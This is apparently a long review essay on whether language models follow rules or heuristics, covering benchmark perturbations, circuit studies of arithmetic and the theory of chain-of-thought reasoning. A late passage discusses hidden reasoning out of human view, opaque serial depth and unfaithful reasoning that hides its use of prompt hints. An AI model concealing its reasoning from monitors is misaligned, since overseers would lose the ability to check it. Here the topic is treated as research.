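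More reasoning effort didn't close the gap between real and fictitious articles. GPT-OSS-20B's gap was 3.10 points at low effort and 4.36 at high effort, an increase within the margin of error.

### Rules for an invented language

The tests so far start with a task the model does well and look for a drop. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, instead looked for success on tasks where familiar patterns of text lead to the wrong output. "Stochastic parrot" is a phrase from a 2021 paper, and people often use it to mean that language models only recombine superficial patterns in their training text. The researchers described the rules of invented languages in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and collected 50 responses per rule from each of five models. (Two of the five were the same Qwen model with its reasoning mode on and off.)

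In one experiment, the prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. One version asked for a story in a new language built from those pairs, and another asked for an ordinary English story despite the list. The rare pairs made up about 57% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical response to the first version and 0.2% in its typical response to the second. Both versions included the list, so the difference came from the instruction and can't be explained by the model merely repeating what was in the prompt.

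The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems. In one task, the first system uses -qw for the past tense, -jx for the present and -kz for the future, while the second uses -jx for the past, -kz for the present and -qw for the future. A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. This task had about 15 such constraints. Another had about 17, and its answer shared no characters with the prompt.

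Qwen with reasoning switched on sometimes matched the answer key exactly. On the task with no shared characters, its typical similarity to the key was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 distinctive strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated passages, so it is very unlikely that the models had memorised the tasks.

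An exact match is much stronger evidence of rule-following than a high score on a familiar task, because such a translation can go wrong in so many ways. Failures are less informative, because a system that followed each of 17 constraints 95% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all of them only 42% of the time. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some models form abstractions from the meaning of an instruction, without claiming to know what those abstractions are.

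### Four versions of an easy question

A model that has a rule should apply it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 136 families of questions. Each family has four versions of an easy problem, such as counting the mugs in a picture or reversing a string, that differ in names, order or layout. Eighteen models answered each question six times.

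For each question, the researchers calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be correct. If c of the six answers are correct, this is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. A model that gets five out of six right therefore scores 5/15, or one third. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four questions, so a single mistake in 24 answers is enough to reduce it from 1 to one third.

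On this strict measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%, while its accuracy on single answers was 97.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0% on the strict measure and 91.2% on single answers, though refusals accounted for 4.4 points of the gap.

A model that lacked the procedure for a family should fail on all four versions, but this was rare. Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had just one failed version. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the figure was 80.5%, only slightly above the 77.4% we'd expect if its failures on the four versions were unrelated. Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one, although human reviewers had judged all four to have the same logic.

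The models may still have rules that they apply across questions, despite these errors. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting overlapping objects. Someone who knows how to count can still miss a mug hidden behind another one. In 42 of the 132 failures on simple text procedures, nearly all of them by small models, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

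The errors most relevant here are rarer, making up about 8% of the wrong answers. In these, the model either accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question and ignored what had changed, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. The 8% is approximate because another model labelled the errors. Still, these errors suggest that current models sometimes answer from remembered text even when they could easily follow the correct procedure.

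### Reworded mathematics

GSM8K is a widely used set of school arithmetic word problems. Its questions, or close copies, are probably in many models' training data. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite the problems with a new story but the same numbers and answer. For example, a problem about a plague infecting people might become one about a rumour spreading. Human reviewers then checked every new problem.

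The researchers also applied the method to two earlier collections based on GSM8K. GSM-Symbolic replaces names and numbers, while GSM-Plus makes various changes, such as adding irrelevant sentences. These are the average drops in accuracy from the original GSM8K problems, across 14 model configurations:

| Change to the problem | Average drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1.17 |
| New story | 4.02 |
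| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | 2.36 |
| GSM-Symbolic with a new story | 8.28 |
| GSM-Plus | 5.37 |
| GSM-Plus with a new story | 13.53 |

Every model did worse when the story changed, and the drops were larger when the researchers combined changes. When they tried the method on other benchmarks, accuracy fell by about 5% on one from 2022 and not at all on one from November 2025. We'd expect this if the drops came from exposure to the original questions, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

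Singh and colleagues found more direct signs of memorization while checking the problems. In some flawed versions, the numbers had changed and the original answer was wrong, but models gave it anyway.

### When the score misleads

Rewording can make a problem harder. In one GSM-SEM problem, a shopper with $1,100 spends "all but $11". In another version, she has 1% of her money left. The second version requires an extra calculation, and models often did worse on it. A model that used a procedure for solving word problems would also make more errors if it had more steps to carry out, so the extra errors don't show that the models lacked such a procedure.

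How Singh and colleagues selected problems may have added to the difficulty. They first gave each new problem to three older models. If all three succeeded or all three failed, the problem had to pass an additional filter, and in the strictest setting they discarded it. That setting produced the study's most striking figure, an average relative drop of about 28%. Discarding the problems that all three models solved leaves a harder set, and it is probably harder for other models too, because Kelly and colleagues found that models often fail on the same questions.

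A change can also require a skill unrelated to the rule. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways that left the mathematics unchanged, such as reversing each word or writing the text in a zigzag. For nearly all the disguises, they explained how to recover the original. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 50% for some models with publicly available weights.

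Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth across the page and 65% when it ran up and down. Since the problems were identical, the difference must come from reading the text. Asking the models only to restore the original text would help to separate reading from problem-solving, much as Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks did for the alphabet. Claude 4.6 Opus's score dropped by an average of 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly classified the scrambled text as an attack. Judged by its scores alone, it would seem to reason about as badly as the weakest models.

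Published variants can leak into training data, which instead raises scores. The scrambled alphabet that Long and colleagues used in 2026 comes from a critique published in 2023, and the problems were available to download, so a recent model may have trained on it. There is no evidence that this explains GPT-5.4's score, but it is easy to check by testing the model on a new order. The 26 letters have about 4 × 10²⁶ possible orders, so one drawn at random on the day of the test is almost certainly new. Long and colleagues recommend trying other orders.

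Singh and colleagues designed their method to produce new problems on every run, but this only partly solves the problem of leaks, because the new problems have the same answers as the originals. A model that recognises the original behind the new story can still answer correctly from memory. In MemoReason, where some answers change and others don't, only three of the nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same.

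Finally, we need to know how people do on the changed task. Without Lewis and Mitchell's human participants, we couldn't tell whether the new alphabets made the simple analogies harder for everyone. The main experiments in MemoReason and GSM-SEM compare models only with one another. Long and colleagues took their human score of 51.5% from Webb and colleagues, whose participants each did six problems online in at most ten minutes for $3. People with more time or a larger reward might have scored much higher.

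Even a study that includes people may not compare them fairly with models. In Humanity's First Exam, people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. But the researchers had chosen questions because some model failed on them, then kept only those that at least three out of four people solved. They also gave people only one version of each question, once. If a person had a 90.8% chance of getting each version right, independently of the others, they would get all four versions right only 68% of the time. So we don't know whether people would be more consistent than the models on this test.

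## Comparing rules and heuristics as predictors of errors

A score on a changed task measures how often a model goes wrong, but two methods can get the same score and fail on different questions. To tell such methods apart, researchers can write down several candidate explanations of the model's behaviour, work out what each predicts for every question, and see which predictions best match the model's answers, including its mistakes. An explanation that always predicts the correct answer will match poorly if the model is often wrong.

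### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, used this procedure on questions like the one above. One way to answer is to convert 110 cm to 1.1 m, which is less than 1.2 m. Another is to compare the numbers and the units separately. The number 110 is bigger than 1.2, which favours the first length, but a metre is bigger than a centimetre, which favours the second. Each comparison is a heuristic, a cue that gives the right answer on many inputs but not all.

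The correct answer depends on the margin

M = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units in metres, and the logarithms are to base 10. The first bracket is the number difference and the second is the unit difference. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, M = (2.04 − 0.08) + (−2 − 0) ≈ −0.04. A negative margin means that the second quantity is larger, and at the boundary, where M is zero, the two are equal.

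| Comparison | Number cue favours | Unit cue favours | Margin | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 m or 2 cm | first | first | 4.65 | first |
| 900 cm or 1.2 m | first | second | 0.88 | first |
| 110 cm or 1.2 m | first | second | −0.04 | second |
| 20 cm or 1.2 m | first | second | −0.78 | second |

If both cues favour the same quantity, it must be the larger one, so weighing the cues gives the same answer as converting. If they conflict, a system that relied only on which quantity each cue favours would answer the last three questions the same way and get at least one wrong.

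Sasaki and colleagues count a comparison as a boundary item if its margin is between −0.2 and 0.2, which means the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller. Their metric units of length differ by a factor of at least ten, so two lengths in different units can be this close only if the length with the smaller unit has the larger number. The cues therefore always conflict on boundary items with different units.

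Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, was right almost every time when the margin was between 1 and 2 in either direction, but only 75% to 79% of the time on boundary items. This drop is inconclusive, because a model that converted units slightly inaccurately would also make most of its mistakes on close comparisons.

### Predicting the model's preferences

To compare the explanations, Sasaki and colleagues fitted surrogate models, which are simple formulas that predict a language model's preference from a chosen set of cues. They measured the preference as the average log-probability per token of the first answer minus that of the second. Most surrogates were ridge regressions, which are weighted sums fitted with a penalty on large weights. They fitted the surrogates on 20,000 comparisons and tested them on 5,000 others. They also tried small neural networks, which can fit curves and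 sudden jumps.

The table gives the percentage of the variance in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences that each surrogate explained for metric lengths:

| Cues in the surrogate | Regression: all items | Regression: boundary | Small network: all items | Small network: boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct margin | 69.0 | 2.2 | 86.5 | 35.6 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 69.2 | 3.5 | 87.3 | 35.9 |
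| Number and unit differences | 71.2 | 6.3 | 95.7 | 73.6 |
| Signs of the two differences only | 81.7 | 76.3 | – | – |

On boundary items, the correct margin explains about 2% of the variance, while which number is bigger and which unit is bigger together explain about 76%.

The 2% makes unit conversion look worse than it should. If a model converted perfectly and always preferred the right answer by the same amount, its preference would jump at the boundary, but a regression on the margin can only fit a straight line. With margins spread evenly from −6 to 6, the best line would be nearly flat around zero and would explain only about 5% of the variance on boundary items.

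The small networks provide a fairer comparison because they can represent the jump. With them, the margin explains 35.6% of the variance on boundary items, less than half of what the two differences explain. A network that receives both differences can add them to get the margin, so its advantage must come from how the margin divides into a number part and a unit part. An exact converter's preferences wouldn't depend on that division.

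Some of the dependence might come from the wording of the answers, since a model may assign "110 cm" a higher probability than "1.2 m" whatever the question. Averaging over tokens reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Other surface features explain little. A surrogate using first digits and units reached 18.6% on boundary items. Swapping the order of the quantities also had little effect, as the model chose the same quantity 93.9% of the time.

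The pattern was similar in the other models and in most of the unit systems. The exception was a mixture of metric and imperial lengths, where the signs explained less of the variance over all items than the margin did (70% against 78%), and neither explained any of the variance on boundary items. This is probably because some of the units are similar in size. A metre is only 9% longer than a yard, so knowing which is longer is little help in working out the answer.

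### Changing the cues inside the model

Surrogates show only which cues correlate with the model's preferences. To test whether the cues affect its answers, Sasaki and colleagues used a form of activation patching, which copies internal values from a network's run on one input into its run on another. They trained a search procedure to find the part of the model's internal values that best matched each proposed variable. They then took the number difference from one comparison and the unit difference from a second, and put both into the model's run on a third.

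Suppose the first comparison has the numbers 5 and 2, a difference of about 0.4 in base-10 logarithms, and the second has kilometres and metres, a difference of 3. The sum is positive, so the altered model should choose the first quantity. Averaged over three layers, the model gave the predicted answer 89.1% of the time. On the same test pairs, replacing the two quantities on a common scale gave 80.8%, and replacing the four original numbers and unit sizes gave 77.7%. Chance was 50%, and controls with random or mismatched parts stayed close to it. However, a trained search can also find ways to steer a network that the network doesn't normally use.

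This result is weaker evidence for heuristics than it seems, because the researchers calculated the predicted answer by adding the exact differences, which is the correct rule. The experiment suggests that the model compares the numbers and the units first and then combines the results, rather than converting each quantity and then comparing. Both methods always give the right answer if carried out exactly. The evidence that the model relies on rough cues comes from the surrogates, where the signs performed so well.

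Sasaki and colleagues say that their methods don't rule out exact computation, which may exist alongside heuristics in the same model. They claim that number and unit cues describe the model's behaviour better than the alternatives they tried. They also found that a related model that writes out its reasoning often converted the units explicitly.

### Arithmetic by a "bag of heuristics"

The phrase "bag of heuristics" comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which examined four models, chiefly Meta's Llama3-8B, on arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. Every answer was a single token, so the models had to produce the whole number in one step.

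To find the parts responsible for the arithmetic, the researchers ran the model on 226 − 68, replaced one component's activity with its activity on 21 + 17, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads carried the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the model produced the answer. The researchers then repeated the test on individual neurons (hidden units) in these MLPs. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's arithmetic.

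Next they plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and looked for patterns. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to a particular remainder, to a digit pattern such as a 5 in the tens place, or to two equal numbers. A program then compared each neuron with each heuristic. If k problems fitted the heuristic, the program listed the k problems on which the neuron was most active or contributed most to the right answer. It assigned the neuron to the heuristic if the two sets of problems overlapped by at least 60%. This labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

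Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on problems that fitted it by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. A single problem usually fits several heuristics, so the remaining neurons can often still produce the answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer from the heuristics that fitted a problem reduced accuracy almost to zero. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered accuracy much less.

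The heuristics explain where most of Llama3-8B's correct answers come from, but they aren't yet much help in predicting which problems it will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. They expected that fewer heuristics might apply to the second group, but on average more did. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was only slightly lower on the problems the model got wrong.

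### Circles, digits and months

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied largely the same models and proposed a more orderly method of addition. They found that the models represent a number by its position along a line and on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number a is at the angle 360° × a/T, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. With T = 10, 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. The total is 432°, the same position as 72°, which represents 2, the last digit of 12.

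The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, an older open model, patching in the actual internal values for one of the numbers raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34, and patching in values calculated from the line and circles raised it by up to 7.21. The line and circles therefore capture most of what the model uses for addition. They worked less well for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, where a generic statistical summary of the same values had a larger effect.

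In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. When they copied the units group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into the model's run on 347 + 231 = 578, the answer became 573. In Llama3-8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. If the copied sum required a carry, the next digit usually didn't change, so the model seems to handle carries elsewhere.

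They suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of this process. For example, a neuron for even results would help with the units digit, and one for results from 900 to 999 would help with the hundreds digit. They checked this idea on a small scale by inspecting individual neurons.

The strongest evidence for an organised method comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums, weekdays and hours. In one layer they found 28 neurons that fall into groups, and each group computes the sum's position on a circle with a particular period. Switching off these neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in that layer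 reduced it only to 86%.

This account also explains some mistakes. Most of the model's errors with offsets of up to a full cycle came when the answer had to go past the end of the cycle, as with two months after December. When the model got a month question wrong, copying its internal result into an ordinary addition problem made it output the correct sum in 63% of cases (for 20 months after October, the sum is 30). So the model had often added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

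Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, confirmed that many of the same neurons matter for arithmetic problems written in symbols, in words or as Python code. When a model succeeded in one format but failed on the same numbers in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one repaired over 97% of failed additions and subtractions. But neurons this late in the model may already carry the answer, so copying their activity could repair the output even if the two runs had calculated it differently. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same heuristic labels in all three formats, although the labels overlapped considerably. The set of neurons that matter therefore seems to change less between formats than the labels researchers give them.

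These results weaken the claim that the models have only an unordered collection of heuristics, but they don't contradict Nikankin and colleagues' finding that many specialised neurons contribute to each answer. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) states that there is still no unified account of the models' arithmetic.

### When heuristics add up to an algorithm

Sasaki and colleagues call a cue a heuristic if relying on it alone gives the wrong answer for at least one pair of quantities. The number difference and the unit difference are both heuristics by this definition, but their sum is the margin, which always gives the right answer. A system can therefore combine two heuristics into an exact algorithm if it uses the size of each difference and weights the two equally.

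If the weights are slightly unequal, the algorithm makes predictable errors. Suppose the unit difference has a weight of 0.9. The total for 110 cm and 1.2 m is then 1.96 − 1.80 = 0.16, so the system wrongly chooses 110 cm. When comparing centimetres with metres, it can be wrong only if one length is less than about 1.6 times the other. For millimetres and kilometres, the limit is about four times. If the system uses only the signs, no choice of weights will make it exact.

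Addition works similarly. If one group of neurons computes that the last digit of a sum is 2, and another computes that the sum is between 18 and 27, the two facts together determine that the answer is 22. A model that can compute both facts for any pair of numbers can always add correctly.

A rule therefore differs from a bag of heuristics because its parts cover every case and combine in a way that guarantees the answer, however many parts it has. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe don't guarantee the answer, because they match their patterns imperfectly and each shifts the scores only slightly. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right. The groups that Feucht and colleagues found are closer to an algorithm, since the neurons in a group together calculate one definite property of the sum.

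Larger numbers would better distinguish rules from heuristics. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a sum of 5,160, whereas adding column by column works for numbers of any length. These studies used problems whose answers fit into a single token, at most about three digits, and a large set of specific heuristics could give exact answers over that small range. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

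### Explanations missing from the list

The surrogate that predicts best may still be the wrong explanation, because the true one may not be among those compared. Suppose a model does convert units but sometimes misplaces the decimal point, especially when the units are far apart. Its preferences will depend on the units as well as the margin, so a surrogate with separate number and unit differences could easily predict them better than the margin does. None of Sasaki and colleagues' surrogates represents a converter that makes this kind of mistake.

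Adding more cues doesn't necessarily help. Their largest surrogate included all the heuristics they had defined and explained 88.6% of the variance over all items. On boundary items it explained 68.7%, less than the two signs alone, even though it included both. The researchers had fitted its weights to all the comparisons, and those weights weren't the best ones for items near the boundary.

In the arithmetic studies, the researchers' expectations also influenced what they could find. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted neurons into patterns that people can recognise. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons by how well their activity distinguished the sums at each digit position. For Llama3-8B, this selected about 60% of the neurons in a layer, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Intervening on either set of neurons changes the model's answers, so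 that effect doesn't show that either description is the best one available.

One safeguard is to check how much a flexible predictor can explain. Over all items, the small network that received the sizes of the number and unit differences explained 95.7% of the variance, while the signs alone explained 81.7%. An explanation based only on the signs therefore leaves out something systematic.

Researchers can also choose new questions for which the explanations predict different answers. For example, they can ask whether 1.2 m is longer than 1.1 m, 110 cm or 1,100 mm. These three lengths are equal, so a model that converted units exactly should treat the three comparisons alike. A model that gave the unit difference a weight of 0.9 would get the comparison with 1.1 m right and the other two wrong. With centimetres and metres, that model would still be right when one length was several times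 the other, whereas a misplaced decimal point could cause mistakes even then.

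## Testing the network alone or together with its text and tools

In the arithmetic studies, the models had to give the whole answer in a single token, so they could not write down intermediate results. In ordinary use, a current model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. It may also write a program and run it with an interpreter, which is a separate piece of conventional software. Whether the system is symbolic can depend on which of these parts we include in it.

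The same is true of Turing's machine. The head that moves along its tape is only a finite table of instructions, such as "in state 1, if you read a, write b, move right and switch to state 2". The system has a separate memory only if we count the tape as part of it.

### The network as a processor

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues propose that a transformer can act as the head. On this hypothesis, the network can be the processor of a symbolic system whose memory is the text it reads and writes, even if the network isn't symbolic itself.

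They describe how this could work when T5 copies or reverses a string. At each step, the network attends to one position in the input, reproduces the token it finds there, and adds that token to the output. Choosing the position resembles location-based addressing, in which a computer fetches the contents of a numbered memory cell regardless of what the cell contains. For "reverse k l m", the steps are:

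| Output so far | Position to read | Token there | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 3 | m | m |
| m | 2 | l | m l |
| m l | 1 | k | m l k |

The output also records progress. If the input has n tokens and the network has written w of them, the next position to read is w + 1 for copying and n − w for reversing. The network can recompute this position at every step from the input and the output so far.

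Only part of this mechanism is an abstract rule. "Read position 3" is the same for every letter, but Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suppose that T5 learns to reproduce each token separately, and that during pre-training it had already learned to reproduce the letters that appeared only in the test. Such a system would have a symbolic architecture but could still fail on a token it hadn't learned to reproduce.

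### Why T5 did better at producing strings

The hypothesis came from a gap in T5's results on the reversal test without mixing, where it usually copied and reversed strings correctly but failed almost completely at the three detection tasks. T5 produces a string in steps, and at each step it can attend to a new position and reread what it has written. To classify a string, it encodes the input once and gives one label, so it has to make any comparison of several letters inside the network.

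This explanation fits the gap, but classification didn't require a long series of steps. A string of ten letters contains 45 pairs, and a network can compare them all at once. T5 also detected repetitions well when the letters didn't indicate the class. So the task was possible without an external memory, though the lack of one may have made the rule harder to learn than the misleading cue.

The gap has other possible explanations. The copying task begins with the word "copy" or "reverse", which names the operation, while the detection tasks have no such word. Since networks tend to learn whichever cue is easier to extract, this difference alone might have produced the gap. An eight-letter answer also gives the learning algorithm eight tokens to correct, whereas a label gives it one. Finally, T5 was pre-trained to produce text, which probably made copying especially easy.

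Two changes to the experiment would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could drop the instruction and make the choice between copying and reversing depend on something harder to detect, such as whether the first and last letters match. T5 would still have its external memory, so under the hypothesis it should still do fairly well. They could also train T5 to write out its comparisons before giving a label, and check whether its detection scores rise.

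### What written steps add in theory

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. It can do more work in parallel on a longer input, but the number of operations it can do one after another in a single pass hardly grows. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the consequences. If the precision of a transformer's internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length, then without writing out intermediate steps it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve.

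Written steps, or "chain of thought", relax this limit because each new token becomes part of the next pass's input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much difference the number of steps makes for an input of length n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
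| About n | Simulate any finite-state machine |
| About n² | Find out whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time |

The first two rows imply that a transformer can't do the tasks in the rows below them, but only if certain standard, unproved conjectures in complexity theory hold.

The positive results come from a proof that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t steps of its own. The written tokens record what the machine did at each step. To find the symbol now under the machine's head, the transformer adds up the head's movements to get its position, finds the most recent earlier step when the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote at that step.

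Attention computes averages rather than sums. Suppose the tape head moves right, right and left, which takes it to positions 1, 2 and 1. The average movements after these steps are 1, 1 and 1/3. If the transformer compared these averages, it would wrongly match the first step with the second and fail to match it with the third.

Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call a layer-norm hash. If the head is at position x after i steps, the transformer forms the list

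(x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i)

and rescales it to length one, which cancels i. The first and third steps both become (½, ½, −½, −½), while the second becomes roughly (0.63, 0.32, −0.63, −0.32). Multiplying two such lists number by number and adding up the results gives 1 only when the positions are the same. Attention can then retrieve the right step by its address, whatever symbol the machine wrote there.

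The construction uses an idealised form of attention that divides all its weight equally among the best matches. It also needs numerical precision that grows with the length of the text, and a slight change to the normalisation used in ordinary transformers. Other proofs use different assumptions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer with constant precision can compute in T written steps whatever a circuit with T gates can, if its embeddings grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with standard attention can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited and precision grows logarithmically.

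Real models lack unlimited steps and precision, just as real computers lack an unlimited tape. It is a more serious limitation that the proofs use hand-picked weights. They show that a transformer can be the processor of a general-purpose symbolic system, but not that training makes it one. They also don't explain T5's results, because a circuit of small fixed depth can detect repetitions or palindromes without writing anything.

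### How much happens between two tokens

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a model that reasons in text to a person in a room with a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. In symbols,

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the text so far, M is the network and ⊕ adds the new token to the end. Models do store internal values from earlier tokens in what engineers call a KV cache, but this only saves time. The network could recompute the same values from the text, so in a standard transformer the text is the only memory that lasts from one pass to the next.

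A model can still do a lot of computation within a single pass. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure the longest chain of operations a model can carry out without a readable step. They calculated upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. These are elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, so they don't correspond to steps in an argument.

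Some new designs give the network a second memory. The model in *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) passes internal values from one token to the next alongside the text, so someone who examined only the text would miss part of the memory. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a token as a readable step only if the model learned its meaning in pre-training on material that people can understand and still uses it as that kind of material.

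Outsiders can't always tell which design a commercial model uses. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, Chivers (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* that the model did more of its reasoning out of human view. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as replying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra can't be carrying a long chain of hidden computation from token to token, because that would increase the depth far more.

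The division of reasoning between the network and its text also changes as models improve. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. But *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that models also reason better without writing when they predict text more accurately, and after some architectural changes. A higher score for the whole system could therefore come from written reasoning or from the network itself.

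### What a correct derivation is evidence of

Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, to show how little a written derivation may reveal. Suppose a model writes the first five numbers and then 42. It could have combined all the earlier numbers by the usual formula:

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

It could also have produced the same text by using a shorter formula that needs only the last number, 14 × 18/6 = 42, or by remembering the sequence. The numbers in the text might not stand for their usual values either. A system could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads, and its calculations would still work.

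A correct derivation is therefore evidence about the intermediate results, but not about how the network got from one to the next, because every step might be a lookup. Someone doing long multiplication recalls that 9 × 7 is 63 without deriving it, and follows the procedure by arranging and combining such facts. Likewise, a system could follow the multiplication procedure even if its network only recalled each small product, provided the system used the written results.

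Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested whether the steps a model writes out work like variables in a program. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model to multiply numbers and to find the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers. The model was almost always right when it wrote out its steps, but without them it began to have trouble at three-digit multiplication and failed on larger numbers. Removing the words from the steps and leaving only numbers and symbols didn't reduce its accuracy, so the steps didn't need to read like an explanation.

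They then changed individual numbers in the working and let the model continue. In 8493 × 7, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, so the carry is 2. The next is 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, which puts a 5 in the tens place of the answer, 59451. When the researchers changed the carry to 4, the model wrote 59471, as the procedure requires, because 9 × 7 + 4 = 67. The model was therefore using the written carry like a variable.

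Sometimes the change didn't affect the answer. When the model was multiplying 7967 by 1, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit in the working changed correctly, but the model still gave the product as 7967. It had apparently learned to copy any number multiplied by 1 instead of using the digits in the working. Such shortcuts were the most common reason a change didn't have the expected effect. A reader who saw only the original, correct working couldn't have told which numbers the model was using.

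The training in that study taught the model one particular procedure. The evidence for models in general use is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models took an answer from a hint in the prompt without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. In other experiments, models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. But the review also cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what determines the answer, when the model needs it to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which how much the text influenced the answer varied widely from task to task.

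*Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a more extreme case. It trained models on reasoning swapped between problems, so the reasoning was unrelated to the problem it accompanied. These models did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning, and often better. They kept writing invalid reasoning and giving correct answers. The content of the text can't have led them to those answers, so the text wasn't the memory of a symbolic procedure, even though removing it might have lowered their scores.

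*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should evaluate intermediate steps for both validity and faithfulness, and that the evaluation should include records of any tools the model uses. This is sensible, but validity and faithfulness need separate tests, because an answer can result from an invalid derivation or be unaffected by a valid one.

If a model writes a program that loops over a string, the interpreter that runs it stores the variables and applies the instructions to whatever symbols it receives. The interpreter is therefore symbolic by any of the definitions in use. The network chooses or writes the program, which it might do by following a general method or by adapting a similar program from its training data. GPT-4's success with code on the scrambled alphabet is thus a result of the network and the interpreter working together.

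### Fixing the boundary before the test

If researchers decide where the system ends only after seeing the scores, they can credit successes to the network and blame failures on its tools. They can avoid this by settling the following steps beforehand:

1. **State which system the claim is about.** It could be the network in a single pass, the network with its text, or both with an interpreter. The settings belong in this description too, since GPT-5.4's score depended on its reasoning effort.
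2. **Choose problems of adjustable length.** For example, a prompt could give made-up rules for moving between states and ask for the state after 5, 20 or 100 moves. Short problems may not need any external memory.
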